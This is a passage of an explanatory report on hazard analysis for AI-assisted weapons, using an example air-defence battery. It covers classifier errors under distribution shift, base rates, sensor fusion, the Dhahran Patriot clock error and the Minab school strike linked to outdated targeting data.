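An appendix describes how to grade a defect that the analysis finds, by counting the independent interlocks or human actions that still stand between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if none remain, serious if there is one, medium if there are two and low if there are three. Suppose a defect makes the battery label a friendly jet hostile. An IFF interlock and the crew's approval remain, so the risk is medium. It rises to serious when the IFF equipment is down. It should also count as serious if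 the crew bases its approval on the lack of an IFF reply, because the two safeguards are no longer independent.

### Three ways to analyse one hazard

Engineers have several methods for finding the causes of a hazard. The examples below use three of them to examine how the battery could fire at a friendly aircraft while the crew is approving each shot.

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A small tree for the battery looks like this:

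- The battery fires at a friendly aircraft. This requires all three of the following:
  - The computer labels the aircraft hostile, for either of two reasons:
    - The classifier mistakes what it is.
    - The tracking software joins its radar echoes to an attacker's track.
  - IFF does not clear the aircraft, for either of two reasons:
    - The aircraft's transponder is off or broken.
    - The battery's equipment loses the reply.
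  - The crew approves the shot, for either of two reasons:
    - The crew has no other evidence.
    - The crew has contrary evidence but trusts the label.

The tree also lets analysts estimate how often the system will shoot at a friendly aircraft. The classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless tracks, or one of the 200 friendly aircraft on a busy day. Suppose that IFF fails to clear one friendly aircraft in ten, and that the crew wrongly approves one in fifty of the shots that reach it. The expected rate is then 1 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500 wrong shots per busy day, or one every 500 busy days, which is the rate used in the risk rating above.

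That multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the crew treats a missing IFF reply as proof that an aircraft is hostile, and so approves half of these shots, the rate rises to one every 20 days. If the battery's own receiver has failed, every friendly aircraft seems silent, and the rate rises to one every two days, which is 250 times the original estimate even though the tree has not changed.

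Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting with the components. The analyst lists the ways each one could fail and traces how each failure would affect the whole system.

| Component | Possible failure | Effect on the battery |
|---|---|---|
| IFF receiver | Stops passing on replies without reporting a fault | Every friendly aircraft seems silent |
| Clock that times radar detections | Runs slow | Tracks drift away from the aircraft's true positions, and an IFF reply may attach to the wrong track |
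| Interceptor's seeker, the sensor that guides it near the target | Loses its target and picks up another object | The missile turns towards a friendly aircraft flying near a real attacker |

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on commands. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, the analyst maps who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and which information flows back. In the battery's case, headquarters directs the crew, the crew directs the computer and the computer directs the launcher, while radar tracks, IFF replies and status reports travel the other way. Third, the analyst asks of every command whether harm could follow if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong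 order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these things might happen.

| Command | What makes it unsafe | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters tells the crew to hold fire | Nobody gives the command | Friendly aircraft return early, and headquarters does not know they are near the battery |
| The crew orders fire at track 27 | The crew gives the command | The computer has moved the number 27 from an attacker to a friendly jet |
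| The crew approves a shot | The command comes too early | The IFF check on that track is still running |
| The crew permits automatic fire | The permission lasts too long | The raid is over and friendly aircraft are coming home |

Every part of the battery works as built in these four cases. The reused track number resembles Cox's account of what happened aboard the Vincennes. The permission might linger because the watch changed and the new crew didn't know which mode the battery was in. Making the permission expire after a set time would limit that hazard, and this fix belongs near the top of the order of preference because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

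In this example, only the fault tree showed how the causes combine and how much the estimate depends on the crew judging independently of IFF. FMEA added the seeker, which the fault tree left out because the analyst had assumed that the battery misidentified its target. STPA added the reused number and the permission that outlasted the raid. A careful analyst who thought of any of these could include it in the other two analyses, so the methods differ mainly in what they prompt people to consider. STPA usually turns up several unsafe versions of every command but provides no probabilities for ranking them.

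### Where AI strains these methods

The three methods work less well on the battery's classifier than on its receiver or launcher. One reason is that a machine-learned function may have no written specification to check it against, as the Department of Defense acknowledged in its 2021 guide to unmanned systems. With conventional tracking software, a reviewer can compare the code with a specification of what each function should do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

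This undermines the standard's approach to software. The battery's classifier has criticality index 1 whenever the battery may fire automatically, so the programme must analyse the classifier's design and code. But a reviewer could read every line of the code that runs the neural network without learning whether the network can recognise a friendly training jet. The 2021 guide judged the existing software analyses sufficient for now but likely to become insufficient for autonomous functions, which could leave authorities unable to certify the software.

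Another difficulty is that software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates. If the classifier mistakes one type of training jet for a missile when it approaches head-on, it may do so nearly every time, in every battery with the same software. The 0.5 percent in the fault tree is then only an average over the aircraft in the test data. If a squadron of those jets arrives at the base, the error rate for them could be close to 100 percent.

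FMEA also requires components that an analyst can consider separately. A neural network produces its answer from many numerical weights acting together, and no identifiable part is responsible for recognising training jets. The analyst would write "gives the wrong label" in the classifier's row of the table, with no cause and no list of the circumstances in which it happens. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

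Khlaaf's conclusion that the hardware methods are unsuitable for AI is more convincing for their numbers than for their diagrams. An engineer can still put "the classifier misidentifies the aircraft" in one box of a fault tree and see that only IFF and the crew then protect the aircraft. The battery also contains a lot of ordinary hardware, which FMEA was designed for. Ordinary software around a model can create hazards too. Khlaaf cites a self-driving system in which a calculation produced an invalid number instead of a speed limit, so the car could accelerate out of control.

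### Proposed answers

Khlaaf recommends building on 882E, because it covers whole systems, and adding an operational design domain, which is a written description of the conditions a system is designed for. The idea comes from self-driving cars. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. By the same logic, an assessor should judge the classifier for a stated use, not in general. The analysts work through combinations of conditions, record the hazards in each, choose fixes and rate the risk again.

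Khlaaf's categories include the application, the users and legally protected characteristics such as age and race. These suit commercial AI services better than air defence, so the battery's designers would need categories such as aircraft type, weather, IFF status and firing mode. Ten aircraft types, four kinds of weather, two IFF states and two firing modes already make 160 combinations. By working through them, the designers could discover before the squadron arrives that the data doesn't cover the training jet.

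The paper also distinguishes safety from meeting requirements. A battery could satisfy a requirement to engage every track labelled hostile within ten seconds and still shoot down friendly jets. It needs a separate safety requirement, such as not launching at any track whose IFF check is incomplete. Khlaaf describes estimating failure probabilities for AI as an open problem, so there is still no reliable source for the classifier's entries in the probability column of the risk matrix.

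STPA avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a failure rate or a broken component. Barrett and colleagues add a set of prompts about AI to it. For each element of a control loop, including the decision rule, the controller's picture of the situation, the sensors and the delays, the prompts connect known characteristics of AI to ways of losing control. In the battery's case, a prompt about the controller's picture might lead an analyst to ask what happens when the air force introduces a drone newer than the training data. The paper demonstrates the prompts on an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring system, which shows how to use them but not that they uncover more hazards than an experienced analyst would. It covers only a simple control loop in operation and leaves systems with several AI agents for later work. STPA also cannot determine which aircraft the classifier will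 misidentify, so the analyst still needs measurements of the classifier's errors.

The 2021 guide takes a more practical approach and restricts what the software may do. It contains 36 safety precepts, of which nine are for programme managers, twelve for operation and fifteen for design. Although the Pentagon wrote them for unmanned systems, many would apply to the example battery:

- The system should select and engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance.
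- Crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible in the sequence.
- After a safety-significant failure, the system should move to a safe state chosen beforehand.
- Behaviour that the system has newly learned should not affect its safety functions until someone has validated it.

The precept on learning addresses a hazard that there was little reason to consider when the standard was written in 2012. If a classifier keeps learning in service, its earlier test results no longer apply, and initially identical batteries can begin to behave differently from each other. The guide therefore also recommends that operators be able to switch learning off.

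Other precepts are less strict than they first appear. Under one, weapons should fire only with the consent of a human, or of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified. A control entity can be software, so the battery's computer could supply the consent during a raid. Designers should also "minimize the potential" for hitting friendly or unintended targets, but the precept sets no threshold. Programmes may depart from any precept if they document an engineering reason, which the official who accepts the risk should review. According to the guide, its measures for autonomous functions reduce the risk of mishaps but do not fully prevent them.

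### Do these methods predict accidents?

Mylius reports a non-military example in which two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a Google service. Google concluded that finding the defects they identified at the outset would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a substantial result for a small effort, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about online services. It does not show how many of the other problems on the engineers' list would never have caused an incident, or whether a fault tree would have found the same defects.

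In a stronger test, separate teams would each use a different method to analyse a weapon's original design, without knowing its accident history. Researchers would then compare each team's list of hazards with the accidents that followed, counting the causes it missed and the hazards it listed that never led to an accident. Secrecy about weapon designs and near misses makes this comparison difficult.

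Even then, the researchers would have to separate hazards that nobody found from those that were known but not fixed. Tests had already revealed the misclassifications behind the Patriot shoot-downs, for example, so it would be wrong to count those shoot-downs as failures of hazard identification.

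## How sensors and classifiers misread a scene

The engineer traces errors from the sensor through the rest of the chain to measure how often, and in which conditions, the example battery misidentifies an aircraft. If a radar gives a wrong position, the tracking software receives no indication of the error, and the classifier then labels an object that is not where the display shows it.

### Sensor errors

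Radar picks up unwanted echoes, called clutter, from things such as rain, hills and birds. Filtering software lets some clutter through because it looks like a target. In radar images of the ground, clutter can resemble a target in both intensity and pattern, according to *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025). An echo can also bounce off a building or hillside on its way back, which makes the radar register an object where nothing is flying.

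A camera's image processing can cause detection errors. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested neural networks that detect drones in thermal video. In one recording, the camera apparently adjusted its contrast automatically, and the network stopped detecting a drone that was still visible in the following frames. In another, the network marked characters in the on-screen text as drones.

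Opponents cause some sensor errors on purpose. Jamming fills a radar's receiver with noise, so the radar detects real aircraft late or not at all. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver treats as genuine. If the example battery used a false satellite-navigation signal, it would miscalculate its own position, and its tracks would no longer line up with those of neighbouring units. Heavy jamming is often obvious to a crew, but a display based on a spoofed position may look normal.

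### The clock error at Dhahran

An error in time can do as much damage as an error in position. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's calculation of time.

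The battery's clock recorded time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer converted that number into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each converted tenth came out slightly short. The audit's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tenth. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

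The computer used the time to place the "range gate", the region of sky in which the radar would look next for the missile. The computer discarded echoes from outside the gate. The clock error moved the gate away from the missile by a distance that grew with the missile's speed and with the time since the last restart.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
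|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the audit gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the battery at Dhahran could not have tracked a Scud. Patriot lost that ability once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would take about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100.

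The Army had known of the problem for two weeks, since Israeli users reported on 11 February that they had measured a 20 percent shift after eight hours. US units had no comparable data, because Patriot lacked a built-in recorder and American commanders feared that portable ones might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that nobody else ran a battery for so long, and did not work out when tracking would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February about "very long run times", without saying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented large shifts.

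The rounding error mattered little in the conditions Patriot's designers expected. They had planned for aircraft and cruise missiles at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and for only a few hours of operation in one place. After four hours, the drift would move the gate by about nine metres for a target at that speed. The example battery's attackers fly at 300 metres per second, so after 100 hours the same drift would put their tracks about 100 metres off. The engineer should therefore test the software for at least as long as a crew might leave it running, and against the fastest target it could face.

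### Tracking errors

Even when every sensor report is correct, the tracking software has to work out which reports belong to the same object. If two aircraft fly close together, the software may merge them into one track. The example battery's crew might then see a single attacker and miss the friendly fighter chasing it.

The opposite error splits one object into two tracks. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) simulated a system that follows drones using mobile-phone signals. The system detected the drones far more often than it tracked them correctly, largely because it assigned two identities to one drone at the same time. In the example battery, a split could make one attacker look like two and waste an interceptor. Splitting a friendly aircraft would be more dangerous, because the battery might link the aircraft's IFF reply to only one track, leaving the other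 without a reply.

A tracking system can also swap the identities of objects that are close together. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) tested two methods of tracking several drones with a laser scanner. Neither method swapped any identities when the drones stayed more than five metres apart, but swaps occurred when the drones crossed at close range. A method that weighed several possible matches instead of committing to one reduced the number of swaps to between five and seven. A long-range radar would need a much wider separation because it locates objects less precisely than a laser scanner does at short range.

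Sharing data between units can help resolve such errors, but it can also create them. CNA's *Navy Interoperability* describes a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter that exchange tracking data on the same jet, yet each display shows a different position, course or identity. A better classifier would not fix this, because even if it correctly recognised an attacker, the system could still attach the label to the friendly aircraft beside it.

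### Classifiers in unfamiliar conditions

A neural network's accuracy can fall sharply under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in its training data. Such shifts are hard to avoid on battlefields. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at a United Nations disarmament institute, who argues that conditions there will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and check a system. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points out that even the public collections of infrared images taken from drones differ in place, time of day, altitude, sensor and weather.

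Three experiments from 2026 measured how much such differences matter. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained a network to find drones in clear colour video, then added artificial fog at ten levels of thickness. Lenhard and colleagues trained a network on thermal video from one camera and tested it on video from another camera that had filmed the same drone flights. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images of them near a factory, in a city and in woodland. A separate trial changed only the radar's downward angle.

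| What changed | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (Levy Birkental and colleagues) | Share of drones found | 92% in clear air | 38% in the third-lightest fog |
| Sensor (Lenhard and colleagues) | Detection score from 0 to 1, covering both misses and false detections | 0.69 when trained on the same camera | 0.46 when trained on the other camera |
| Place (Shaya) | Share of vehicles correctly labelled | 97% | 23% |
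| Viewing angle (Shaya) | Share of vehicles correctly labelled | 83–89% | 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 26% at 45 degrees |

All three studies used public data and commonly available networks, so their figures don't indicate the error rate of any fielded weapon. The figures may also exaggerate some effects. The artificial fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were, and evenly spread fog did less harm. The thermal results count misses in single frames, but a tracker may pick up a missed drone in the next frame. Changing cameras lowered the score mostly in one direction, and the score hardly fell when Lenhard and colleagues swapped the roles of the two cameras.

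Some of the drop depends on what lies behind the target. In the largest thermal dataset, one network missed 12 percent of drones against water and 68 percent in urban scenes. It missed 65 percent when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, compared with 38 percent otherwise. An assessor whose airbase is next to a city would not see these differences in an average over all scenes.

Two networks with similar test results can also react differently to new conditions. For *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a 2025 study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on simulated radar images of military vehicles. The copies differed only in their random starting values. They scored between 70 and 87 percent on real images taken from angles similar to those in training, but between 11 and 96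 percent on real images from a steeper angle. The steeper set contained only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact range is uncertain. Even so, an assessor would have to test the particular copy that goes into the weapon.

Adding the missing conditions to the training data helps. When Levy Birkental and colleagues made half of the training images foggy, the detection score in moderate fog rose from 0.23 to 0.83, while the share of drones found in clear air fell only from 92 to 90 percent. The network still failed in the thickest fog. Designers also have to anticipate a condition before they can add it. In Shaya's trials, accuracy depended mainly on how close the test angle was to the nearest training angle, and spreading a fixed number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

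### Reliance on the background

A network can learn to use anything that separates the categories in its training data, even something unrelated to the target. Shaya tested for this by blanking out the vehicles in a standard collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Using only the thin frame of ground left around the edge of the picture, a network still named the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With the complete images the network scored 99 percent, a result that had looked like near-perfect recognition of vehicles.

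The collection of 40 civilian vehicles has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed from the image, the network still identified it 63 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. In new places the background misled the network, and hiding it raised accuracy from 23 to 31 percent. A larger network, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more. This difference was not visible in ordinary test scores, which were almost identical for the two networks.

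The example battery could have the same problem if its classifier learned to recognise hostile drones from recordings made over one stretch of coast. It might then flag harmless aircraft over that coast and miss attackers elsewhere. The engineer can check for this by repeating Shaya's test, which involves removing the target from the recordings and seeing whether the labels stay the same. The test requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings.

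Adding training data on some objects can also make a network worse at identifying objects that the data covers poorly. Shaya trained a network with images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but with images of a few types only at other angles. When those angles were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network identified the few types correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when no type had images at the test angle. It mostly labelled them as one of the well-covered types. The battery's designers could therefore make errors about a new friendly drone more likely by adding plenty of data on enemy drones and none on the friendly one.

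### Deliberate deception

An opponent may deliberately try to create the conditions in which a classifier performs worst. A decoy imitates a target's appearance to a sensor, which causes a false alarm and may use up an interceptor. An adversarial pattern is a marking or a change to an image designed to make a neural network give the wrong label, often without looking suspicious to a person. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists adversarial changes and electronic jamming among the conditions that radar recognition should withstand.

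Armed forces publish little about how well their classifiers resist deception, but experiments that change image backgrounds give a rough idea of how fragile an ordinary network can be even without a deliberate attack. Shaya cites earlier work in which researchers replaced only the ground around the vehicles in the test images, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to performance against an opponent. The example battery's 0.5 percent false-alarm rate applies to ordinary air traffic. If attackers send 20 decoys and the classifier flags half of them as threats, the crew gets ten more false alarms, about twice as many as harmless traffic causes on a busy day.

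### Why most alarms can be false

The example battery's classifier flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and only 0.5 percent of the others. These rates sound excellent, but the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many hostile tracks there are:

share of flags that are wrong = harmless tracks flagged ÷ all tracks flagged

| | Busy day | Day with one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 10 | 1 |
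| Other tracks | 990 | 999 |
| Hostile tracks flagged (99%) | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Other tracks flagged (0.5%) | 4.95 | 4.995 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 83% |

On the busy day, one flag in three is wrong. With only one attacker, about five in six are wrong, although the classifier is just as good. With no attackers, every flag is wrong. Statisticians call the share of hostile tracks the base rate, and people who overlook it tend to trust a flag far too much.

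In 2003, Patriot faced roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, about 95 percent of the example battery's flags would be wrong.

Distribution shift makes the problem worse. If unfamiliar weather raised the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 5 percent, five flags in six would be wrong even on the busy day.

### Moving the threshold

Designers trade false alarms against misses by moving the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a track. The table below adds three invented thresholds to the original one. It assumes that the scores of hostile and harmless tracks follow two slightly overlapping bell curves of equal width.

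| Threshold | Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile tracks flagged | False alarms on a busy day | Attackers missed on a busy day | Wrong flags, busy day | Wrong flags, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 99.8% | 19.8 | 0.02 | 66% | 95% |
| Original | 0.5% | 99% | 4.95 | 0.1 | 33% | 83% |
| High | 0.1% | 96.5% | 0.99 | 0.35 | 9% | 51% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 88.2% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1% | 10% |

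The very high threshold makes nearly every flag on a busy day correct, but the classifier misses more than one attacker a day instead of one every ten days. A low threshold may be best if the IFF check and the crew reliably catch false alarms, but each false alarm is far more dangerous if the battery fires automatically. The threshold that suits a heavy raid may be wrong for a quiet night, so someone has to decide when to change it.

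Real detectors show the same trade-off between missed targets and false detections. Of the networks that Lenhard and colleagues trained on the largest thermal dataset, the one that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 percent, and 37 percent of its detections were false. Another missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its detections were false.

The designers need a better classifier or additional evidence to improve both columns at once. With one attacker among 1,000 tracks, keeping wrong flags to one in ten of all flags without missing more attackers would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000, 45 times lower than the battery's. Showing that a classifier had achieved this would take a great many tests.

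### Combining several sensors

Additional evidence often comes from a second type of sensor. Suppose the example battery added an infrared camera whose classifier had the same error rates as the first, and flagged a track only when both classifiers did. If their errors were independent, the battery would flag one in 40,000 harmless tracks (0.5 percent of 0.5 percent) and still flag 98 percent of attackers. If a tenth of each classifier's false alarms had a cause that affected both, the battery would flag about one in 1,900 harmless tracks, roughly 20 times as many.

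Measured gains are smaller than this ideal. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, combined visible and thermal video of drones. The system's score for locating the drones rose from about 0.60 with either camera alone to 0.67 with both. But when no drone was in view, the combined system correctly reported this only 69 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the thermal camera and 94 percent for the visible one. It reported a drone whenever either camera gave enough evidence of one, so it combined their false alarms as well as their detections. This result may not hold for the battery, because the recordings contain few frames without a drone, while harmless tracks make up nearly all of the battery's traffic.

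The conditions that degrade one sensor may degrade the others too. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a drone detector that combined a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver. With artificial noise in the picture and the sound, the system was about 97 percent accurate. When all three inputs were noisy, accuracy fell to between 64 and 66 percent, and a system that answered "drone" every time would have scored 64 percent.

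Sensors can also share an error while each appears to work. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, which misalign one sensor's picture with another's, and software faults, which freeze or delay data before the system combines it. On the example battery, a drifting clock could put the wrong time on both radar and infrared reports. If the radar steers the camera, a radar error could point the camera at the wrong aircraft, and the camera's confirmation would then apply to that aircraft.

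Adding a faulty sensor can make the result worse than using one sound sensor alone. For robots that combine cameras with laser scanners, *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the performance of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard score. A design that estimated each sensor's reliability and gave doubtful camera data less weight lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about five for an existing system. Engineers should therefore test the combined system with each sensor degraded in turn, then with all of them degraded together.

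### Confidence scores

A display that shows the classifier's confidence lets the crew treat doubtful labels with more care. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels with 90 percent confidence are correct about 90 percent of the time. Many neural networks are overconfident. In Suttorp and colleagues' system, when the cameras reported a drone, both typically gave that label about 99 percent support. The designers had added a rule to withhold uncertain detections, but it had no effect because the uncertainty never reached even the lowest limit they tried.

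Designers can correct overconfidence by rescaling all the confidence scores after training. Golovchits and colleagues did this for one system and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15 to 6 percentage points. Rescaling left the order of the scores unchanged, so they still separated errors from correct answers no better than chance. A different training method appeared to produce scores that separated them much better, but the errors came from too few recordings to establish the difference.

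Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the designers calibrated the example battery's classifier on a test set in which half the tracks were hostile. In that set, 99.5 percent of flags would be correct, so the display might show "99.5% hostile". On the busy day, only 67 percent of flags would be correct, and on the day with one attacker, only 17 percent. The designers would need to adjust the confidence for the traffic they expect, and that expectation could be wrong during a surprise attack.

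### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and refusing to classify

A separate check can look for inputs unlike the training data and keep the classifier from labeling them. Such checks work well when the difference is large. Rainey and colleagues tested their check on networks trained on radar images, and it rejected all 7,200 ordinary photographs and all 7,200 images of random noise.

Unfamiliar objects are much harder to recognize as unfamiliar when they resemble familiar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports tests on pairs of photographs, one familiar and one unfamiliar. One existing method, ReAct, picked out the unfamiliar image about 96 percent of the time when it was very different from the training categories, but only 73 percent of the time when it was similar to them. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Another common measure sets a detector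 to judge 95 percent of one group correctly, either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, and then counts its mistakes on the other group. On small images from categories held out of training, *TriScore* (2026) misjudged about half of the other group, and a rival method did about as badly. A new variant of a known aircraft, or a good decoy, would probably be one of the hard cases.

A detector may overlook an unfamiliar object completely, in which case the object never reaches the check. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual scores do not count these omissions. An assessor should ask how many unfamiliar objects the system missed, as well as how many it labelled wrongly.

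A classifier can correctly label an input that is unfamiliar to it. Rainey and colleagues compared four of their networks on simulated and real images. On simulated images without the noise added in training, the check for unfamiliar inputs rejected 48 to 92 percent of the images, although the networks classified 91 to 99 percent of them correctly. On real images from similar angles, the check rejected only 16 to 32 percent, but the networks classified only 69 to 87 percent correctly. The researchers concluded that the check could not replace measuring whether the classifier works.

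Refusal still helps somewhat. When the weakest of the four networks refused the 30 percent of real images that the check rejected, its accuracy on the rest rose from 69 to 76 percent. It had classified about half of the refused images correctly. In a separate thermal-video test, Golovchits and colleagues set a limit on uncertainty that removed 17 correct detections and only one false detection. With the limit in place, the system also reported a drone in far fewer drone-free frames, but its overall tracking score fell slightly.

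A refused track keeps flying towards the base, so someone or something else still has to identify it. If the example battery's classifier refused 30 percent of tracks, the crew would have to examine 300 a day without its help. About three of those would be attackers, assuming the classifier refused hostile and harmless tracks at the same rate.

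## How to assess targeting software and general-purpose AI models

The example battery fires only at objects that its own radar has detected. Many other weapons fly to coordinates that someone chose beforehand, sometimes from records several years old. Such a weapon can work perfectly and still hit the wrong place, so an engineer also has to examine the software and records used to choose the target.

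### How targeting software proposes a target

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, helps choose both targets and weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Software of this type collects different agencies' data about a place, such as database entries, satellite images and intercepted signals. It links items that seem to concern the same site, scores the site against the commander's priorities and adds it to a ranked list. Officers approve targets from the list, and planners send the coordinates to a weapon.

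Armed forces want such software mainly for its speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month.

Figures on accuracy are scarce. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These figures are old and cover only object recognition. How often a recommended target is wrong also depends on the records used to select it.

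Records that were correct when an analyst wrote them can go out of date and cause errors. The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

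Planners can also attach the wrong coordinates to a real target. In 1999 the CIA, working partly from outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The New York Times (2026) reports that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Weak inference is harder to spot, because every record may be true. If a lorry from a missile factory parks twice at a warehouse, software may link the two sites, even if the driver was only delivering furniture. The last common error is losing the source's caveats. An analyst may write "possibly a naval store, last seen in 2015", but if the database stores only a category, the officer approving the list sees "naval store".

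### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

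The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 or 2017 a wall or fence separated it from the base, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. Officials who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times said that officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, created the target coordinates from that data. The missiles therefore appear to have hit the coordinates they were given.

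An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, The Decoder reports. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

The age of the satellite images does not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). If both reports are right, the military's images were recent enough to show a school, and someone either missed the signs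 or never looked.

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also reported that people were at fault. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven had contributed, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. According to Torpey's summary of this account, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

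The March and September accounts could both be true. Maven could have contributed to the strike without producing a false record, because people may have dropped a check that they believed the software was doing. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the users and the supplier each thought that checking was the other's job, a hazard analysis that traced who gives and receives each piece of information could have shown before the war that nobody was responsible for it.

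Other failures had little to do with software. Citing sources, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence on potential targets. The sources gave the reason as "expediency". Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. However, Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists, so staff could have reviewed at least some targets before the war began.

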